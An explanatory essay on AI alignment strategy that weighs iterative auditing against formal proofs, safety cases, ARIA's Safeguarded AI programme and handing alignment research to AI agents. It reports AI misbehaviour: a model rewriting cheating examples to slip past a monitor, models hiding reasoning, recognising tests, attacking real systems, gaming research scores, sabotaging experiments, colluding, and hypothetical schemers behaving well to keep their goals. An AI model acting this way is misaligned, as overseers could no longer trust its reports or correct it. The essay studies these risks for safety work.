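Experience with real models is less reassuring. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the most worrying early behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview appeared when staff used the model for complex work, rather than in the evaluation suite. When the company first gave staff access, it did not know how much risk the model posed. Monitoring did catch the problem, which fits the plan, but only after people had begun to rely on the model.

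Bowman next assumes that alignment is tractable but not trivial. Ordinary training can go wrong, so developers need the audits, but they can fix what the audits find without a deep breakthrough. In one case Bowman described, a fault persisted through fairly substantial safety training. A colleague then noticed that the team had forgotten to include a dataset prepared for that problem, partly because of a typo in a configuration file.

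Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) offers broader evidence for the same premise. Claude models improved greatly in automated audits between May and November 2025, and simple additions to the training data were often enough. While training Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed a dataset that had made the model much more likely to recognize when it was being tested. The final model was less likely to recognize tests and also less misaligned, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

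The last premise is that theory will not be ready in time. Bowman doubted that researchers would soon understand misalignment well enough to predict whether a particular training run would succeed. The limits of provable approaches support this doubt, since the certificates available for language models mostly cover single prompts or one part of a filter.

### Train, audit and retrain

Under these premises, the developer works in a loop:

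1. Fine-tune a pretrained model to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. Audit it at several points during training, using many methods in parallel.
3. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, look for the cause in the training data, the logs and earlier versions of the model.
4. Go back to a point before the fault arose, change the training and try again.
5. Release the model when the audits no longer find anything, and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends the developer back to step 3.

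If the attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer should change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable.

Bowman acknowledges several drawbacks of this approach. It largely gives up on "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". Many warning signs will be ambiguous, because there is no sharp line between an error and a deliberate pattern. Each retraining could require discarding much of an expensive training run. And once systems reason much better than people, they may evade the audits in ways no human tester would think of.

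Bowman argues that whatever level of confidence a developer can reach in the near future, it will get there sooner by building and testing safeguards than by developing a deeper science of alignment. This could be true even if that level is too low. If a society would accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, both approaches might fail to meet that standard in time, and the remaining option would be to wait.

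### What passing four audits is worth

Let m be the chance that training produces a misaligned model, and s the chance that a misaligned model passes every audit. If aligned models always pass, then

P(misaligned | passes) = m × s / (m × s + 1 − m)

Suppose m is 20% and the developer runs four audits that each catch 70% of misaligned models. If the audits are independent, the probability s that a misaligned model passes all four is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. A model that passes then has about a 0.2% chance of being misaligned (0.00162/0.80162). If all four audits miss the same models, s is 30%, the same as with one audit.

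| Chance that training goes wrong | Four audits that are independent | Four audits that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 80% | 3% | 55% |

The model and its test results are the same in all four cases. The developer doesn't know m and can't easily tell how far its audits share weaknesses, such as the model being able to recognise them as tests. Two careful people could look at the same clean audits, and one could put the risk at 0.2% and the other at 55%.

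The 70% is also a guess, and developers could do more to replace it with a measurement. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60% of known faults than if it catches 99%. It proposes a method from software testing, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults and count how many the tests find. Treutlein and colleagues did this on a small scale and caught three saboteurs out of three. That result is still consistent with a detection rate as low as 37%, since an audit with that rate would catch all three about 5% of the time. With m at 20%, one audit that weak would leave a 14% chance that a passing model is misaligned.

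Bowman wanted a harder version of this exercise, in which researchers who know every audit try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If they succeed, the developer learns that its audits can miss a misaligned model. Failure is only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers can try just a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

### Why retraining can use up the tests

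The calculation describes a model that passes on the first attempt. Matters get more complicated when a model fails and the developer tries again.

If the developer discards the failed model and starts again with an unrelated training method, a misaligned model from the new run is no more likely to pass the audits than one from the old run. But the failures are evidence that the developer's training often goes wrong. Suppose the developer initially thinks its methods are equally likely to produce a misaligned model 20% or 80% of the time, and its audits miss the same misaligned models. If the first model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is 23%. If three models fail and the fourth passes, the chance is 53%, because three failures in a row are 64 times as likely at the 80% rate as at the 20% rate.

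Training the model directly on its audit results is much riskier because, as Karnofsky warned, it may only teach a misaligned model to hide the problem. Developers could then no longer use the audit to tell good models from bad ones.

The bumpers plan falls between these two cases because the developer changes the training in response to each failure. Some changes will remove the cause, but others will be superficial fixes that only remove what the audit measures. Suppose training still goes wrong 20% of the time, and each superficial fix makes one of the four independent audits useless.

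| Audits made useless | Chance that a passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 20% |

After four superficial fixes, the model passes every audit and the audits provide no information. Bowman thought that a developer with excellent and varied audits could plausibly repeat the loop of auditing and fixing thousands of times without much harm, but that one with only two or three audits might be misled after a handful of attempts.

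An experiment in Anthropic's April 2026 report shows that a monitor that holds up against one attempt to evade it can be weak against repeated attempts. The company took examples of cheating that its training monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. After a single rewrite, the monitor still rated every type of cheating as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the monitor no longer rated about 40% of the types as severe. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor.

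Anthropic protects its audits by dividing its material into three parts, as machine-learning researchers do with data. It uses the audits and monitoring only to detect problems. When they reveal one, researchers build a small separate test that reproduces it and use that test to compare fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the audits nor the test. These precautions make a quick method slower, and the fix for blackmail took several months.

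The separation isn't perfect. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error exposed the model's written reasoning to the code that assigned rewards. Anthropic doesn't know how much this taught the model to keep things out of its reasoning. People can also overfit without this kind of error. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* argues that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to optimize for it, even if it never trains on the test.

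However, a developer doesn't have to keep every test in reserve. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures of alignment are more useful for training and others for checking the result. A developer with six tests might train on two and save four. It might also keep one unused until just before release, since Bowman recommends adding new checks late if the loop has run many times.

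### Whether today's tests say much about stronger systems

Hubinger (2025) argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that audits of current models could be entirely accurate and still be a poor guide to the next generation. He works at Anthropic and thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but he worries that developers haven't yet encountered the conditions that would make alignment hard.

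One of those conditions is work that people can't judge. To score an audit, someone has to decide whether the model behaved well. People can still do this by reading what the model did, though they may need another model's help with long transcripts. When a system's plans become too complex for anyone to follow, the developer no longer has a reliable answer to check the audit against.

Another condition is that the model hides its misalignment well. The misaligned models that researchers had found by late 2025 wrote down their bad intentions and treated invented scenarios as real. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide better. He worries most about reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because gaining money and influence helps with almost any such task. Enough of this training might produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. The agent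 would then have a reason to behave well during training, because good behaviour would give the training nothing to correct and so preserve those goals. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20% to 25%. Nearly two years later, he still considered it the greatest concern and thought developers had barely begun the kind of training that would test it.

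Bayes' rule clarifies the disagreement. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that alignment will stay manageable and that it will become very hard once systems surpass people. If good audit results today are 95% likely in both cases, seeing them leaves the probability that alignment stays manageable at 50%. If the results are 95% likely in the first case but only 60% likely in the second, seeing them raises that probability to 61%. Hubinger's position is close to the first calculation.

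One reader replied that the evidence is stronger than that, because good results now should count against older theories, which predicted that AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly even at about human level. Today's models mostly don't. The reader also expects progress to be gradual enough for each aligned model to help supervise a slightly stronger successor. Developers could then learn from several failures, as engineers do after a bridge collapses.

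Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope but sees two weaknesses. First, a misaligned model could do lasting damage without seizing power, by sabotaging the research that developers use to align its successor. Second, smooth progress can still be exponential. If capability doubles with each model, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, the supervisor falls further behind at every step.

Leike is more optimistic, although he also calls the alignment of superhuman systems an unsolved problem. He argues that developers don't have to solve it themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. They can check that model's work because it is in their own field. A reader of his essay objected that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model would make the same ones. Research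 done by those copies would have the same problem as audits that fail together.

Hubinger's argument affects proofs differently. A valid proof about a gatekeeper stays valid when the model behind it improves, so it doesn't rely on weaker systems to predict stronger ones. But a stronger system is also more likely to find a route that the world model omitted. Hubinger himself mostly recommends experiments rather than formal proofs, including studying deliberately misaligned models and reading models' internal states. He hopes this research will let developers predict which training methods are safe when they can no longer judge the result.

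### Plans that survive a wrong assumption

If nobody can be sure which premises will hold, a developer can at least avoid a plan that needs all of them. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends having several plans that depend on different premises. If three plans each have an 80% chance of working and their failures are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one works.

A developer choosing between tests and proofs might use both, auditing its models and putting proved gatekeepers around dangerous equipment. The audits depend on detecting misalignment. The gatekeepers work even if the audits miss something, but they depend on someone being able to specify the dangerous actions. If both conditions fail, the developer could still stop, but it may need governments to make its competitors stop too. The essay describes a report by Barnett and Scher as the broadest plan so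 far. They examine four possible futures and favour building the ability to halt AI development, which, according to the essay, depends on the fewest conditions.

Google DeepMind's plan has some of this breadth, since it includes measures both to align the model and to limit the harm if alignment fails. But a small team that divides ten weeks among three approaches may finish none of them.

### How a safety case combines tests and proofs

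A safety case can use both test results and proofs because it breaks a claim into steps and supports each one separately. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the technique in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers begin a safety case when they start developing a system and update the case until they retire the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence proposed for AI safety cases, including test results, formal proofs, records from real use and explanations of a model's internal workings.

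Suppose the law firm that lost its contracts wants to try the file assistant again. The assistant removes 10,000 files a year, and the firm wants to know how many of those will be files it needs and can't recover. The numbers here are invented.

| Step | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant can remove files only through a small gatekeeper program | Measured: security engineers tried to get around the program and failed |
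| The gatekeeper moves each file to an archive and erases nothing there for 90 days | Proved from the gatekeeper's code |
| At most 0.1% of the files that the assistant removes are files the firm needs | Measured: lawyers checked 3,000 random removals and found no mistakes |
| Staff notice 95% of missing files that they need within 90 days | Measured: in a trial, staff noticed 95 of 100 files that the firm had hidden |

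At most ten needed files a year would go to the archive, and staff would fail to notice about 5% of those in time. So the firm should expect to lose no more than about one needed file every two years, as long as the archive's disks work and nothing bypasses the gatekeeper.

The proof guarantees that people have 90 days to undo a wrong choice of files, but not that the assistant chooses the right ones. Because wrong choices can be undone, an imperfect test of the assistant's judgement can be good enough. The guarantee also holds if the assistant behaves differently during tests. In the third step, the lawyers can reduce the danger of such a difference by sampling removals the assistant has already made in ordinary use, when it had no test to recognise.

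The last step is the weakest because the trial used files of all ages, while the assistant's known mistake was to remove old contracts, which lawyers seldom open. If staff notice only 20% of these removals within 90 days, the firm could lose eight contracts a year. Keeping files in the archive for ten years would help, whereas a stronger proof would not. The engineers would only have to change one number in the gatekeeper and check the proof again.

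Real safety cases for AI models are much harder to write. Bowman reports that the study of Opus 4 considered nine routes to catastrophic harm. Developers of weaker models could argue that a model was unable to cause a disaster, but the study found that current models can "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't plan and carry out harmful actions without leaving signs that the company would detect. Several other claims depend on this one, because they treat the lack of warning signs as evidence that severe misalignment is unlikely. The report acknowledges that if the first claim is wrong, many of the others fail too.

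*Anthropic Risk Report* accepts that the first claim is probably true for now, but doubts that the company would notice if something went wrong. It points out that the company's models attacked real systems during tests, and that the company discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI, even though models had had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation. The commentary also doubts that answering a fixed list of threats provides much evidence about threats that aren't on it.

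Outside review can find such weaknesses if the reviewers are free to look for them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's case on behalf of the evaluation organisation METR. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. They say Anthropic required no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

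Anthropic's claims rest mainly on tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models, but a proof could strengthen some steps in the argument. The company runs many of its models in sandboxes, and engineers can specify precisely which computers a program may contact. A verified sandbox could have stopped the models in those tests from reaching real systems, if the people who set it up had connected it to the right network.

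## Whether AI labour can make provable approaches fast enough

To build a verified sandbox, engineers have to specify which computers a program may contact and then prove that the sandbox enforces this. Estimates that provable approaches will take many years often assume that people do both. In 2026, AI systems made the proving much faster, but they did much less to speed up deciding what to prove.

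### Two very long proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof runs to 129 pages and skips many steps that experts find obvious. Formalizing it means writing out every step for a proof checker such as Lean. Mathematicians expected this to take years. One of them, Kevin Buzzard, had a five-year grant to do it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

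In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed a formal proof in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic published the result in September and reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The successful attempt used a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a shared graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on, so any agent can see what to prove next.

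Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people gave the AI agents occasional advice on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. On the fifth morning, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major step, but they finished it that evening.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as in the first run and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Researchers supplied 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas (small supporting theorems) from the first run. Some of the saving probably came from a newer model and the larger team, but the agents also had to work out much less about what to prove.

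The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof, which originally filled about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents and finished formalizing the proof in 24 days, with 43.1 million lines of Lean.

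Fifteen people had earlier spent six years formalizing just one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper. The article describes an AI workflow that formalized the same theorem and three others in about seven months. One of the workflow's developers said that a complete formalization of the classification was still very far off, but Axiom released one less than eight weeks after the article appeared.

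The work also uncovered mistakes. Axiom found 34 places where it had to depart noticeably from the published arguments. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe an alternative route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

Nobody will read 43 million lines of Lean, so people have to trust the checker. Anthropic ran two independent checking programs on the Fermat proof. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't rely on the compiler feature used in the bogus proof of the same theorem. Trail of Bits found the bug behind that bogus proof while experimenting with code review by an OpenAI model, and Lean's developers fully fixed it within five days. AI can evidently help find weaknesses in checkers as well as write proofs.

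### Deciding what to prove

Mathematicians have agreed on the meaning of Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries, and a program confirmed that Anthropic's version of the statement matched the one in Lean's main library. "The assistant never removes a file that the firm needs" is also short, but nobody can prove it in Lean until someone defines "needs". The definition would have to cover a contract that nobody has opened for ten years but that might decide a future lawsuit. Unlike a proof about whole numbers, this one would also require a world model of how the firm's staff use files.

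Mistakes in a specification are also harder to notice. While working on Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents usually checked one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. If a false statement had got past this check, the agents would still have run into trouble later, because they couldn't have proved it. A bad safety specification may be provable, so trying to prove it may not reveal the mistake. For example, with a suitable gatekeeper it would be easy to prove that the assistant removes only files more than a year old, but the law firm would still have lost its contracts.

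Both projects also started from arguments that people had already published, while a proof about a new AI system would have no published argument to follow. This is probably the smaller obstacle, since Anthropic reports that Claude has formalized many of its own new results while still working out their proofs.

Buzzard's five-year grant is about 166 times as long as the 11 days the agents took, which gives a rough estimate of how much AI could speed up proofs. A hypothetical verified control system might take people ten years, with seven spent on proofs and three on the specification and world model. The same speedup would cut the proofs to about 15 days, but the project would still take just over three years, and even instant proofs would save only another 15 days.

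Three years instead of ten could still change which method is worth funding. In the earlier example with three possible deadlines, the provable approach had a 2%, 15% or 50% chance of being ready in 1, 5 or 15 years, and scored about 0.10 against 0.18 for the quick method. If faster proofs raised those chances to 5%, 50% and 65%, the overall chance of being ready would be

0.3 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.41

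and the score would be 0.41 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.18. The two methods would then be almost exactly tied. The new chances are invented, like the old ones, but they show that the case for quick methods depends partly on an assumption about proof speed that is now out of date.

### ARIA's change of plan

The British research agency ARIA has already had to adapt its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to this change. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed-safety framework. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verifiable gatekeepers. The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that could use the tools, and applications.

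In November 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations, so he now expected models to gain many of the skills the programme needed without special funding. Applications were about to close, and he thought ARIA would probably select none of the teams. He proposed a broader toolkit instead, with a formally verified firewall as a possible first demonstration.

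Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would use the tools for training, because a proof would be harder for a model to cheat on than a programming test.

ARIA then cancelled a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. It explained on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Part of the plan had been to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. A gatekeeper reduces the danger much less if people can use an equally dangerous model without one.

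Ammann, who had defended the framework against its critics, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May 2026, Ammann set out a new thesis for the programme in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had moved the £18 million meant for machine learning to the tools. Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It would begin with cybersecurity, where the need is urgent and verified software has a good record. In an earlier US programme, verified components withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Proofs have usually become much harder as systems grow, but Ammann expects AI to change that.

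ARIA ended the machine-learning part because general models were improving so quickly. It did so before any team had tried the second phase, so the pivot is not evidence that gatekeepers fail technically. The rapid improvement in models is good news for the speed of proofs, but the news for adoption is bad.

The original programme's strongest claim, that a gatekeeper could let a powerful AI do broad, useful work safely, also remains unproven. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it would provide little evidence for this claim, because its specification concerns network traffic, which engineers understand well.

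Writing specifications takes human effort. As part of its work on mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, one ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. The programme therefore funds tools that help people state their goals, find hidden assumptions and look for counterexamples. AI can help with these tasks too, but people still have to decide which risks they accept.

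Ammann doesn't think people have to trust AI agents blindly for this work, but he says their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are. The programme is still monitoring whether it can assume leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't remain steerable, fast proofs may be much less useful. A provable approach that relies on AI labour therefore also relies on the quick methods used to align that AI.

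### Letting an early AI researcher do the work

A developer could therefore combine the two approaches by using quick methods to build the trustworthy AI researcher that Leike hopes for, and then having it develop stronger methods for its successors, possibly including proofs. This is often called bootstrapping.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes such a programme as a sequence of agents. People and many copies of Agent N study how to align the next model, Agent N+1. They then estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. People delegate more of the research with each generation. The argument needs four premises:

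1. Agent 0, the first in the sequence, is not scheming.
2. Each new agent is only slightly more capable than the last, so Agent N is able to do the research that Agent N+1 requires.
3. People can check the research, or have good reason to trust it.
4. The developer has enough lead time to complete the sequence.

In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues make the related point that only an aligned model provides this benefit. A sandbox may prevent a misaligned model from doing damage, but it can't make the model do honest research. The value of quick alignment methods could therefore go far beyond the harm they prevent directly.

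Agent 0 may not have to be perfectly aligned. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, so that small flaws shrink over the generations.

Whether this happens makes a large difference. The table assumes five handovers from one generation to the next, with a 5% chance of failure at the first.

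| Chance of failure at later handovers | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| Halves each time | 91% |
| Stays at 5% | 77% |
| Doubles each time | 8% |

These numbers are invented. All three results also assume that Agent 0 is not scheming. If there is a 20% chance that it is, and a scheming Agent 0 always ruins the sequence, even the best result falls to 72%.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but is unsure how hard it is to reach. With a good start, he gives the AIs more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month. That figure leaves out much of the difficulty, because he assumes developers have separately dealt with scheming and other problems that make tests misleading. He calls a rushed handover hugely risky and would much prefer more time.

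Under the draft roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, a developer would hand over to AIs only once they are capable enough to automate both AI development and safety research, and it has made them sufficiently aligned and competent at safety work. By default, the developer would stop increasing the AIs' general capabilities once they could automate both kinds of work. It would then spend most of its remaining lead on making them aligned and competent at safety work, and save the rest for the AIs to use after the handover. The stopping point is a compromise, because more capable AIs would be more helpful but harder to control.

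### What automated researchers have achieved

Several experiments in 2026 tested how well AI systems can do alignment research. In April, Anthropic gave Claude a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model acts as teacher to a stronger one. The weak teacher stands in for people who will have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. Researchers measure success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

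PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full potential − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with ideal training, a PGR of 0.5 means the student reaches 70%.

Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached a PGR of 0.23. Anthropic reports that Claude then worked on it for five more days and reached 0.97. According to The Decoder, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had their own workspace and shared their findings in a forum. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

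The result is impressive, but The Decoder reports that the gains disappeared in production. Anthropic also found that the agents gamed the score in ways its researchers had not expected. It concluded that automated research is already practical for problems with a measurable outcome, and that the bottleneck is moving to the design of good evaluations. Proofs have a similar bottleneck, since people still have to define success well enough that an AI can't satisfy the definition without doing what they intended.

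A larger study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 post-train models to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. For deception, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in an audit with longer conversations.

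The comparison favoured the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop one idea, whereas the agents could test and revise theirs. Benchmarks also already existed for the failures, and Anthropic acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging. The study describes how an automated researcher might hide a step, such as using the benchmark's data, so that its method passes an automated review.

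Other experiments suggest that people still contribute most at the start of a project. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) studied how agents create benchmarks and found that people played a pivotal role in coming up with ideas. Agents also did poorly on a test of locating hacks. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (January 2026) reported on four research projects that used earlier models. Only one was completed, on detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training. AI did at least 95% of that project's experimental design, execution and writing, while people contributed mainly to the initial hypothesis.

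These results support a limited form of bootstrapping. AI can already speed up the search for better quick methods when the failure is known and a test measures it reasonably well. But aligning Agent N+1 will also require finding failures that nobody has described yet.

### Sabotage, unclear answers and too little time

A misaligned AI researcher could corrupt the work, much as Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment in the sabotage scenario from summer 2026. Larger teams add other problems, such as the coordination failures, collusion and sabotage that groups of Claude agents showed in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). A saboteur that also helped to train the next model could pass on its goals.

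One reply is to start with AIs that are less likely to scheme. Greenblatt recommends handing over to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed, and probably no smarter than top human experts. They could still work more than 30 times as fast as people. Before the handover, developers can treat every AI as untrusted, monitor its work and limit its access.

Formal proofs offer better protection against sabotage for part of the work. A sound checker will reject a false proof, so people can use proofs from an AI they don't trust, unlike most alignment research. But a saboteur could still write a specification with a subtle gap, or leave a way of causing harm out of the world model. People should keep the most control over the specification and world model, and have several different AIs search both for gaps.

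Research can also be wrong without any sabotage. Greenblatt describes making later handovers go well as an open-ended task whose results people can't check effectively. An AI trained to satisfy human reviewers might produce arguments that merely sound convincing. The *AI 2040* roadmap suggests practising on problems that are hard for the AI to check but that people can check afterwards. For example, an AI could design a rocket without testing it, and people could then see whether it works. It could also try to rediscover unpublished results in AI safety. Nobody knows how well skill at such tasks would carry over to judging whether a successor is aligned.

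Developers can also hand work over to AI gradually. If an AI is good at experiments but poor at strategy, people can keep making the strategic decisions until a later model is better at them. Greenblatt warns that this becomes less practical as competition speeds up, because people may take too long to decide.

Even good research may not finish in time. The roadmap estimates that while AI speeds up AI research labour by 3 to 15 times, it would speed up safety research by only about 3 times on average, because safety results are harder to check. A developer with a six-month lead would therefore get the equivalent of about 18 months of safety research at today's pace. The roadmap acknowledges that, with so little time, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of its own plan.

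The main reply is that AIs could help gain more time, for example by designing ways for countries to verify that others are keeping an agreement to slow down. The extra time could help both approaches, but governments would have to be willing to make such an agreement.

The threefold speedup is also an average, and it varies widely between tasks. If all the work on a ten-year provable programme went three times as fast, it would still take more than three years, but a proof with a clear specification might take days. With a six-month lead, a developer could plausibly verify its sandboxes and the gatekeepers around its most dangerous equipment, and use them to contain an early AI researcher aligned with quick methods. Specifying what it means for that researcher to be trustworthy would probably take much longer.
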